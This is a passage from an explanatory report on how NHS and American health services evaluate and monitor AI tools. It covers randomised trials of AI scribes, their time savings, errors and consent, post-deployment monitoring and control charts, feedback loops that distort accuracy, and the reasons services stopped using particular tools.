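Only Nabla's result is statistically significant, but that does not prove Nabla is the better product, because the two intervals overlap widely and the trial was designed to compare each scribe with no scribe. UCLA would have needed many more doctors to tell the products apart.

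Low use explains much of the modest result. If Nabla saved time only in the 29.5% of visits where doctors switched it on, the saving in those visits was roughly a third (9.5 ÷ 29.5). A hospital pays for the licence whether or not the doctor uses it, so the 9.5% saving across all visits is the right figure for a business case. The difference between the two figures indicates how much more time the hospital might save through better training.

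The doctors' answers about burnout, task load and exhaustion improved with both scribes. They improved at least as much with DAX Copilot, which saved no measurable time, as with the other scribe. Perhaps doctors feel better when they no longer have to listen and type at once, even if the total time is the same. But the doctors knew whether they had been given a scribe, and people who receive a tool they wanted may give more positive answers. Lukac and colleagues treat these results as provisional because burnout was a secondary outcome.

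UCLA did not regard the trial as research. In its registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2026), it described the trial as an "operational initiative" to improve its own business before it rolled out one scribe to all its doctors, which it expected to do in spring 2025. A trust with 240 doctors and two shortlisted suppliers could run a similar trial in the months before it signs a contract. UCLA submitted the entry on 9 December 2024, five weeks after the trial began, so somebody could in principle have looked at the first month's logs before naming the outcome. The outcome in the entry covers only the second month, which had just started, and it matches the one that Lukac and colleagues published. But Syfrah's copy shows the entry as UCLA last updated it, in April 2026, so only the registry's older versions could show whether the outcome had changed.

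Managers and researchers at UW Health, the hospital system linked to the University of Wisconsin, chose clinicians' wellbeing as the outcome. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann) describes how 66 clinicians, mostly doctors, received a scribe from the company Abridge in three groups, in random order. The two primary outcomes were a burnout score and a professional fulfilment score. Both came from a questionnaire the health system already used routinely, so a baseline was easy to get. Because there were two primary outcomes, the trial tested each at the stricter 2.5% significance level instead of 5%.

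Burnout fell significantly, but fulfilment did not rise significantly. The share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and the share with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. A supplier could truthfully say that the high-fulfilment group grew by 60%. However, these shares depend on where the researchers set the threshold for "high", and they appear to compare the start of the trial with its end. The prespecified outcome was the average score, which used every clinician's answer and the random order.

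Clinicians used Abridge for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA. To take part, they had to be willing to use it, see at least 20 patients a week and own an Apple device, so they were probably keener than average. They spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. After the team removed extreme values caused by errors in processing the logs, the reduction in work outside normal hours was 11 minutes a day and no longer statistically significant.

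UW Health also reports a cash saving of $4.4 million on virtual scribes, a note-taking service, as the number of clinicians who had one fell from 250 to 35. The NHS seldom employs scribes, as Great Ormond Street notes, so most trusts could not make a similar saving unless they pay for typing.

Other studies of burnout are weaker or less consistent. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout in six American health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no separate comparison group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) pools the available results. Its prediction interval for burnout, the range in which the effect at a new hospital would probably fall, includes zero. Most of the studies tested Abridge or DAX Copilot, so there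 is less evidence about other products.

### More patients or shorter evenings?

In a review for the Rapid Service Evaluation Team (RSET), Shand and Morris found that most evaluations of AI scribes measured only the time saved. A handful measured costs or effects on the wider service. RSET's second phase will follow AI scribes at several NHS sites to see whether the expected benefits appear.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, two of them public. Between 2023 and 2025, 1,809 of the clinicians got a scribe, and a difference-in-differences analysis compared them with colleagues who did not.

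| Per eight hours of scheduled patient time | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 16.0 minutes less | 13.7 to 18.3 less |
| All work in the record system | 13.4 minutes less | 9.1 to 17.7 less |
| Work in the record system outside scheduled hours | 3.1 minutes less | 6.8 less to 0.5 more |

Clinicians with a scribe also saw 0.49 (1.7%) more patients a week than expected. Before adjustment, the number of patients seen fell in both groups, by about 1.5 a week among clinicians with a scribe and 1.8 among the rest, so a clinic that looked only at its own figures would have seen no gain. The additional visits brought in about $167 per clinician per month, before subtracting the cost of the scribe.

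The researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the time saved on notes on other work, such as checking drafts and answering patients' messages, which would explain why evening work hardly changed. The six invented practices from earlier wanted their scribe to cut evening work by 40 minutes per GP per week. The American estimate for primary care is a reduction of 3.4 minutes per eight hours of patient time. A GP who sees patients for 28 hours a week would save about 12 minutes, and the favourable end of the confidence interval would give 36, still short of the target. The Wisconsin result would come to about 45 minutes over a four-day week, but the true figure could be zero. On this evidence, the practices will probably miss their target.

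Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved more time on notes, about 27 minutes. They made up about a third of clinicians with a scribe, or 43% of those whose use was recorded. They may type slowly or write long notes, so a trust cannot assume that reluctant colleagues would save as much if pushed to use the software.

Clinicians at four of the five institutions chose whether to have a scribe, so the study has the usual weakness of a comparison without random allocation. The results also depended somewhat on method. The main analysis found no significant fall in work outside hours, but the fall became significant when the researchers left out either of two institutions or used a different estimator. Rotenstein and colleagues reported the main analysis as their result, but a supplier could have chosen one of the analyses that showed a significant fall.

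### What users say

The Oxford University Hospitals NHS trust tried four scribes between July and November 2025. Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026) reports that 87% of users said they spent less time on documentation, most commonly by one to ten minutes per patient. But 136 people logged only 160 uses between them, so most tried a scribe once, and each product averaged about 40 uses.

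A trust can learn useful things from this, such as whether the microphones work and which product staff find easiest to use. It cannot learn how much time the products will save or which of the four will save the most, and first impressions may not last. The trust wants to use the results in a future procurement, but its record system's logs would be better evidence for that.

Interviews can be more informative when researchers ask what went wrong. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of an NHS pilot in two Midlands counties. The researchers interviewed 45 people, including suppliers and managers, and watched 16 hours of consultations. Some staff used a scribe built into the record system, and others used a separate one on a phone.

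Clinicians liked being able to look at the patient. But many spent a lot of time between consultations removing irrelevant detail from the notes, restoring missing doses and adding codes that nobody had said aloud. Secretaries did some of this work too, so timing only doctors would have undercounted it. Cresswell and colleagues found that the editing offset the gains. No participant supported rolling out the built-in scribe to everyone at that stage, although most expected it to improve.

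The GPs had little time to save because they were used to typing a few accurate lines during the consultation. One said that reading the previous visit's notes now took five minutes instead of 20 seconds. Whoever sees the patient next spends that extra time, and measures of time spent writing don't include it.

The pilot was short and staff were still adjusting the templates, so a mature system may do better. In London, too, clinicians who joined later had fewer problems with templates. Still, a GP practice should be wary of a business case based on results from hospital clinics, where doctors often dictate long letters.

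### What the studies fixed and what people claimed

| Study | Outcomes named beforehand | Result | Later claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, core sites | Share of time with the patient, consultation length, clinicians' and patients' experience | First three improved, patients' experience unchanged | "Transformative" benefits for patients and staff |
| London, emergency department | Patients per shift, time to first note, time until ready to move on | All improved | £834 million a year for England |
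| UCLA | Time per note | One scribe saved 9.5%, the other no significant amount | The same, with burnout treated as provisional |
| Wisconsin | Burnout and fulfilment scores | Burnout fell, no significant rise in fulfilment | The same, plus a smaller budget for virtual scribes |

The London team deserves credit for writing down its hypotheses and reporting the one that failed, but its plan did not specify how to express the results. The report describes the main result as a rise of 23.5% in one place and 16.5% in another, and Cresswell and colleagues cite it as 28%. Vin Diwakar, NHS England's clinical transformation director, told Digital Health that clinicians could spend "nearly 25% more of their time" with patients. If the plan had specified "minutes with the patient per consultation", the result would have been a single figure of about 1.7 minutes.

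Digital Health also reported a 35% fall in clinicians who felt overwhelmed by note-taking. Only two of the nine sites asked staff that question, and 106 answered before the scribe was introduced but 53 afterwards. If unhappy users were less likely to reply, some of the fall reflects who answered and not a change in how clinicians felt.

### Errors, checking and consent

The London evaluation does not include an error rate. In the preceding pilot, reviewers scored notes and letters on a standard checklist and found no consistent improvement. They disagreed so much that the team dropped scoring for the main study and asked clinicians for their opinions instead. Clinicians' satisfaction with the accuracy or completeness of notes did not change significantly. The team had good reason to drop the checklist, but could have replaced it with a count of clinically significant errors, using a written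 definition.

Interviews with clinicians give an idea of what such a count would find. Invented content was rare, but it included diagnoses that nobody had made. One note had "mother" instead of "father". A clinician in the emergency department reported that the scribe sometimes made up the number of times a child had vomited, which doctors use to judge dehydration. Others said it left out negative findings, such as the absence of weight loss. These omissions can make the next doctor repeat the questions.

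At UCLA, the trial recorded one mild adverse event, and doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", an average of 2.7 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. These ratings can't be converted into an error rate, and doctors can report only the errors they notice. At Oxford, users agreed that the record was accurate in 81.5% of logged uses.

Wisconsin had an AI model grade 7,966 notes. The average score for accuracy was 4.44, apparently out of five, but scores varied widely enough that some notes must have scored much lower. Errors in individual notes can harm patients, so the share of notes below an acceptable score would be more useful than the average. These figures from real use are consistent with earlier tests, in which all 20 of Ontario's approved vendors produced notes with errors.

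Some clinicians also changed how they spoke. In the Midlands, they described their findings aloud so that the scribe would pick them up, and one GP felt "a bit more robotic". Saying the reasoning aloud can help a patient follow it, but it can also be inappropriate. One clinician in London had to wait until the patient had left before dictating a worrying observation.

None of the studies measured accuracy by accent or language. In London, clinicians said transcripts were worse for people who spoke English as a second language or used slang, and notes were minimal for one family in which both parents had learning difficulties. One clinician compensated by repeating each patient's main points in plain English. The Wisconsin trial could not have detected such a difference, because 98% of its patients preferred English. In Stanford's emergency department, about a fifth of the patients whose visits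 the scribe recorded needed an interpreter, enough to look for a difference, but the researchers measured only time. An NHS trust in a multilingual city should therefore not assume that the published results apply to all its patients.

Few patients refuse a scribe, though the rate varies with how staff ask. At the London core sites, where patients had to sign a form and accept an observer in the room, 92% agreed. Of the 89 refusals the team recorded, 30 were about the technology or data security and 17 about the observer. The Wisconsin total was 22 refusals, fewer than one patient in a thousand.

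Oxford reports that 99.7% of patients consented. One refusal among the 160 logged uses would give 99.4%, so the percentage must cover more patients than that, but the published account does not give the number. A trust that wants to know whether patients feel free to refuse should record how many patients were asked as well as how many agreed, because patients who are not asked have no chance to refuse.

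## Who checks after go-live, and what makes a service stop?

In England, the trust or GP practice that uses an AI tool has to check it after go-live, and no national body tracks whether it does. Services sometimes stop using a tool, usually because of a complaint, low use or missing paperwork. Among the cases described here, only the Welsh risk score PRISM was stopped because researchers had measured its effect on patients.

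### What can change after launch

A tool's accuracy can fall even if nobody alters the software. Researchers call this drift. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes: a disease can become more common, the population can age, or a risk factor can become less predictive of the outcome. A sepsis alert built before 2020, for example, would soon have been used on wards full of Covid-19 patients with fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis.

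Changes in how records store information can do as much damage. If a hospital replaces its laboratory system and blood results start to arrive under a new code, a tool may treat every result as missing. An error of this kind affected QRISK2, a widely used calculator of heart disease risk. Clinicians had to review seven years of wrongly scored patients, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues report in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*.

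Staff habits also shift, and tracking only the software's accuracy does not reveal this. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust piloted a system that monitors radiology AI from several suppliers, while radiologists regularly compared their own readings with the software's. At one site, clinicians were accepting the AI's output without enough scrutiny. This account comes from the chief executive of the company that makes the monitoring system and includes no figures, but the finding is plausible.

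Finally, the supplier may replace the model, which means testing the tool again.

### A monitoring plan

Stanford Health Care, which belongs to a private American university, monitors its AI tools for system integrity (is the software running properly?), performance (is it still accurate?) and impact (does it still benefit patients or clinicians?). *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach. Each plan specifies the measures, when someone will review them, who must act if a measure changes, and how. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the work is expensive for hospitals with few resources, and that departments often disagree about what counts as success.

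A short list of measures helps limit the cost of monitoring. At UCSF, a public university hospital system in San Francisco, a panel rated possible measures for AI scribes from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. Only those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward.

The table sketches a plan for the hypothetical ward alert from earlier examples, which raises about 150 alerts a month. The limits are illustrative.

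| Measure | When | Limit | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day, and scores with missing data | Daily, automatically | Alerts stop or double, or 5% of scores lack a blood result | IT checks the data feed that day |
| Share of alerts a nurse opens within 30 minutes | Monthly | Below 70% | The ward sister asks staff why |
| Patients who deteriorated without an alert | Quarterly | Sensitivity below 45% | Two clinicians read the cases |
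| Incidents and patients' complaints | As they arrive | One case of serious harm | Pause the same day |
| Software updates | As they happen | Any change to the model | Retest before use |
| The primary outcome, against the comparator | At the date in the evaluation plan | The target fixed before purchase | Renew or stop |

The 70% in the second row is a control limit, a value that chance alone will rarely cross. If nurses normally open 80% of alerts in time, the conventional limits lie three standard deviations either side:

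80% ± 3 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 150) ≈ 80% ± 10 points

A hospital that checks ten measures every month would have about six false alarms a year at the usual 5% level, but only about one every three years with these wider limits.

Wide limits are slow to detect a gradual decline. If the true share falls from 80% to 75%, the monthly figure will take about 11 months on average to drop below 70%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart reacts faster because it adds up small shortfalls. Each month the owner takes the shortfall below 80%, subtracts an allowance of 2.5 points for chance, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. With an alarm at 10 points, the chart would detect the same decline after about five months. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses charts of this type and sets the limits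 so that the chance of any false alarm over 4,000 patients is 10%.

After an alarm, someone has to decide how serious the problem is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests judging it by its scale, persistence and clinical impact. The framework also recommends reviews after incidents, sudden shifts in performance and software updates, in addition to the weekly or monthly ones.

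The plan should name one person, with a deputy, who can pause the tool without waiting for a committee. Staff should also stay in practice with the method the tool replaced, so they can fall back on it during a pause. If a ward has given up its paper warning score, switching the software off may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

Patients can also help detect errors. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, found that patients are often the ones who notice when scribes get drugs or diagnoses wrong, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves, but the scribe omitted "null". Clinicians' checks can miss such errors. Fortune (2025) reports that a GP practice apparently let an AI tool's factual errors into a patient's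 record, although the rules for this type of tool require a clinician to review its output first.

### Why a working alert can look worse

Suppose an alert fires for 200 patients in a month, and 100 of them would deteriorate without treatment. During silent running, the hospital sees all 100 deteriorate and records a positive predictive value of 50%. Then staff start to act on the alerts, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 100. Only 60 of the 200 flagged patients now deteriorate, so the measured predictive value falls to 30%.

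A tool that really had got worse could give exactly the same figure.

| | Silent running | Accurate tool, staff act on it | Drifted tool, treatment saves nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Saved by treatment | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Deteriorated | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Measured positive predictive value | 50% | 30% | 30% |

A trust with a rule to switch off the alert below 40% would do so in both cases, and in the first it would lose a tool that saves 40 patients a month. Measured sensitivity also falls. If another 50 patients deteriorate each month without an alert, the tool's true sensitivity is 100 of 150 (67%), but after go-live it seems to be 60 of 110 (55%), because the 40 patients it saved drop out of both counts. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, describes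 this as an apparent loss of performance in a stable model.

The same effect can harm patients if the supplier retrains the model on the new data. Chislett and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2. Patients with high scores get statins, which make them less likely to have a heart attack. A model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk of similar patients who have not yet had the drug, and the more effective the drug, the larger the error will be.

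### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

The opposite can happen when staff use a prediction to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

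This invented example shows what a monitoring team would see. The centre has 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does not change survival among those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.55 | 0.65 |

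A model can appear to have improved even though twenty more people die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this kind of result can occur with ordinary treatment effects, under simplifying assumptions such as a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature. They also show that a model has changed nothing, and is therefore useless for decisions, if its predicted risks match actual outcomes both before and after go-live. In the ward example, a positive predictive value that stayed at 50% after staff began to act would mean that their treatment was not helping.

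A related distortion affects triage tools that influence who gets a definitive test. If only flagged patients have a CT scan, cancers in the other patients go undetected for some time, so the tool's sensitivity looks higher than it is.

AI scribes mostly avoid this problem, because a clinician can compare a note with a recording whatever anyone did afterwards. For tools that predict the future, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) conclude in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that evaluations without data on the effect of treatment are meaningless, depend on strong assumptions or give only a best case. For the ward alert, the best case is 100 patients saved a month, because treatment can't save more patients than would have deteriorated without it.

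### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to look only at patients who received the usual care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers this for TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert, where nobody can know what would have happened to patients who got antibiotics if they had not. But doctors tend to leave healthier-looking patients untreated, so the group is not typical. An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to an untreated patient if similar patients usually got treatment. The correction becomes unreliable if staff follow the tool closely. If doctors treat 49 of every 50 similar patients, the one untreated patient has to represent all 50. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, which nobody can check.

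Randomising who gets treatment avoids that assumption. It means denying some patients care that a doctor would have given, so it suits only mild interventions with an uncertain benefit. Feng and colleagues simulated a tool that predicts readmission to hospital, with an early follow-up appointment as the treatment. A decline in the tool's performance showed up sooner in randomised data when it affected patients who got the appointment, but later when it affected those who didn't. A chart that ignored the feedback was the fastest in some scenarios and among the slowest in others, so a hospital could not rely on it.

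Chislett and colleagues favour a hold-out set, a group of patients whose scores the hospital hides from their doctors. These patients can still have every treatment, and their records show what happens without the tool. A hospital could hold out one alert in ten, or 20 a month in the ward example. After a year, the 240 hidden alerts would be enough to estimate the true positive predictive value to within about six percentage points. But ten of the 20 patients held out each month would deteriorate, and alerts would have saved four of them, or 48 over a year.

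If the hospital knows that the alert saves people, withholding it from some patients is very hard to justify. If it does not know, the hold-out set also provides the comparison group it lacks, and withholding the alert may do no harm. LungIMPACT used much the same idea when it hid the X-ray alerts on randomly chosen days. It makes sense to hold out patients only until the hospital learns whether the tool helps.

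Choosing which patients go without the score also involves a compromise. A random sample gives the most reliable data, but asking for consent would make it unrepresentative. If whole hospitals go without the score, all patients in one place get the same care, but care then depends on where they live. Volunteers know what they are giving up, but they are rarely typical. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) offer a method for finding the number of patients beyond which the gain in the updated score's accuracy no longer justifies leaving more out. They tested it on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

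Most trusts will not do any of this. A cheaper plan is to treat the accuracy measured in silent running as the reference, monitor the data feed and how staff respond, and judge the tool by its primary outcome against a comparator. A fall in positive predictive value should then lead to a review of cases, not an automatic pause.

### How often do services check?

In an annual survey of American hospitals, 65% of more than 2,400 hospitals used AI or other predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports these figures from a 2025 *Health Affairs* study led by a researcher at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Hospitals with more money that built their own models were more likely to check.

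*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the next year's answers for the US government.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Checked for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after go-live | 58% | 20% | 18% |

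In 2023, 63% of hospitals checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% did so for bias. These figures are close to those in *Health Affairs*, so the two studies probably measured much the same thing. If so, checking became more common within a year. Nearly one hospital in five could not say whether anyone checked its models after launch, even though the chief information officer usually answered for the hospital.

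The survey probably overstates the amount of checking. Only 51% of hospitals replied, and looking at a supplier's dashboard once might count as monitoring. The survey covers private as well as public hospitals, and the government-owned ones seem to be behind. Only 44% of them used predictive AI, compared with 80% of non-profit hospitals, and private hospitals were more likely to report checks on their own data. Responsibility for evaluation was also spread out, with three-quarters of hospitals naming more than one accountable body and a quarter naming four.

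Suppliers rarely plan to monitor their tools after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes American health systems that have thorough intake committees but are much less clear about who checks a tool 18 months later.

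England has no equivalent survey, but Oskrochi and colleagues used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations about the safety files that English standards require. They sent the requests in early 2025, and 204 organisations replied. Those that supplied enough detail had 9,292 digital tools in use, not all of them AI. Only 17% of the tools had both the supplier's safety case (DCB0129) and the organisation's own (DCB0160), and about 70% had neither. Thirteen organisations had complete files for every tool, and 16 had no files.

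These are legal requirements, but no central mechanism monitors compliance. Some trusts may hold files they could not find in time. Trusts also clearly counted tools differently, since the totals ranged from zero to 1,115. Even if the true share of tools with complete files were twice as high, most tools would still lack them. Hospitals may never have listed the harms they should be watching for with those tools.

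Merron (2026), a health minister, told Parliament in March that the government had made no single assessment of how well clinicians are supported in monitoring AI after deployment. Local NHS organisations are responsible for "taking action where tools do not perform as intended".

Dixon (2026), the Health Foundation's chief executive, argues in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead*, a post on the medicines regulator's blog, that formal NHS research is generally sound, if not always quick or cheap, but local service evaluations are "of very mixed quality". Dixon adds that because many are weak, "there are often strong incentives to overclaim the results". Weak studies also provide little evidence against exaggerated claims. Dixon gives no figures, but the claims for OPTICA and the £834 million for scribes fit this pattern.

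Stronger regulation would only partly help. The regulator can check whether a tool is safe and accurate, and whether it remains so as it adapts. Dixon points out that checking whether it saves time or repays its cost may well be outside the regulator's scope, so buyers will have to do that themselves. Dixon wants the methods they use standardised.

### Contract terms that make checking possible

A trust can carry out its monitoring plan only if the supplier is required to cooperate. The wording in this table is illustrative, and lawyers would need to fit it to the trust's standard terms.

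| Term | Possible wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Data and logs | Each month the supplier provides, at no charge, the time, score and software version of every alert | The trust cannot check the supplier's figures |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' written notice of any change to the model | The alert threshold no longer fits the model |
| Payment | The trust withholds 20% of the monthly fee if its audit finds more errors than the agreed limit | The supplier earns the same however many errors it leaves uncorrected |
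| Break or extension | The contract ends after 14 months unless the trust extends it in writing | The tool renews because nobody made a decision |
| Publication | The trust may publish its evaluation without the supplier's consent | Only good results become public |
| Exit | The supplier returns all data in a usable format, and the trust can switch the tool off at any time | A pause or a bankruptcy leaves the trust without its records |

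Suppliers can meet the first term. In the Leeds pilot, the monitoring system displayed its measures within 20 seconds of the AI's output, and two suppliers, Annalise.ai and Qure.ai, supported the evaluation of their products.

Payment is the hardest contract term to write. Suppose the six practices from the invented scribe purchase withheld a quarter of the £14,400 licence fee, or £3,600, unless evening work fell by 40 minutes a week. A supplier that expected to miss the target would add the £3,600 to its price, and it can't control what GPs do with the saved time. Tying payment to things the supplier controls, such as errors and uptime, makes more sense, as does relying on the end date if the tool doesn't achieve the outcome.

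There is little evidence on whether such terms work. The best NHS example is still East Lancashire Hospitals' benefit-sharing contract for its scribe, and no account of payments under it seems to be public. For larger contracts, the Procurement Act's published indicators give the publication term some legal backing, if the trust chose indicators that matter to patients.

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, suggest that policymakers consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring. A legal duty would help small buyers, who can rarely negotiate. But the supplier would be measuring its own product, so buyers would still need the raw logs.

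None of this protects a clinician who uses a free product. Cresswell and colleagues report that many scribe companies market directly to clinicians and offer free use to build support before a formal purchase. Before the Midlands pilot, many clinicians were copying text from such tools into the record, and their employer probably had no right to logs or to notice of changes. Cresswell and colleagues also call the scribe market immature and volatile, which is another reason to keep the first contract short.

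### What made services stop

| Tool | Health service | What happened | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI receptionist | A GP surgery in South Yorkshire | Withdrawn | A patient recovering from a stroke could not make it understand her |
| Helptalk, a translation app | East Lancashire Hospitals, an NHS trust | Trial not continued | Very poor uptake |
| Epic's AI Charting, a scribe | Frimley Health, an NHS trust | Trial paused before it began | No internal approval, and concerns about its regulatory status |
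| Chest X-ray software | An NHS trust | Stopped | The supplier went bankrupt |
| PRISM risk score | The NHS in Wales | Rollout halted | A randomised trial found no fall in admissions |

The South Yorkshire patient had moved to another practice by the time the surgery withdrew its AI receptionist, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Healthwatch found that the system also struggled with regional accents. NHS rules have required practices to meet patients' communication needs since 2016, so the surgery could have tested the system with callers who have those needs before go-live. A measure such as the share of callers who hang up or ask for a person would also have shown the problem sooner, without relying on someone to complain.

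*What AI systems the trust is using/piloting, what for and from when?* reports that East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust stopped its translation app after a three-month trial for non-clinical conversations. Low use is a sound reason to stop. It is easy to measure and appears early, and a tool that nobody uses cannot help anyone. High use is much weaker evidence about whether a tool helps.

Frimley Health halted the launch of Epic's AI scribe before any patient was involved. HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off* first reported this, and Patient Safety Learning summarises it. Scribes that summarise consultations must be registered as low-risk medical devices, and Epic's was not. The trust said the trial had not gone through its internal governance. Epic had planned to start that week, so it is unclear whether the trust would have noticed in time if nobody had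 raised concerns.

NHS England also paused Foresight, a model for predicting people's future health, in June 2025. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that GPs' representatives had not known the project was using patient data collected for Covid-19 research. Foresight was a research project, not a purchase, but a bought tool that relies on GP records could face the same objection, however accurate it is.

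Measured results carry less weight than these triggers. The Welsh Government stopped after a trial, but the UK government extended chest X-ray AI to every English trust three months after LungIMPACT found no faster diagnosis. John Muir Health, a non-profit system in California, kept AI pilots that had poor adoption and results below projections because the suppliers were improving the products in response to its feedback, its chief medical information officer said in *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review). That can be a good decision, because early versions of software often disappoint. But a supplier can nearly always promise a better version, so a buyer that accepts this reason should write down what the next version must achieve and by what date.
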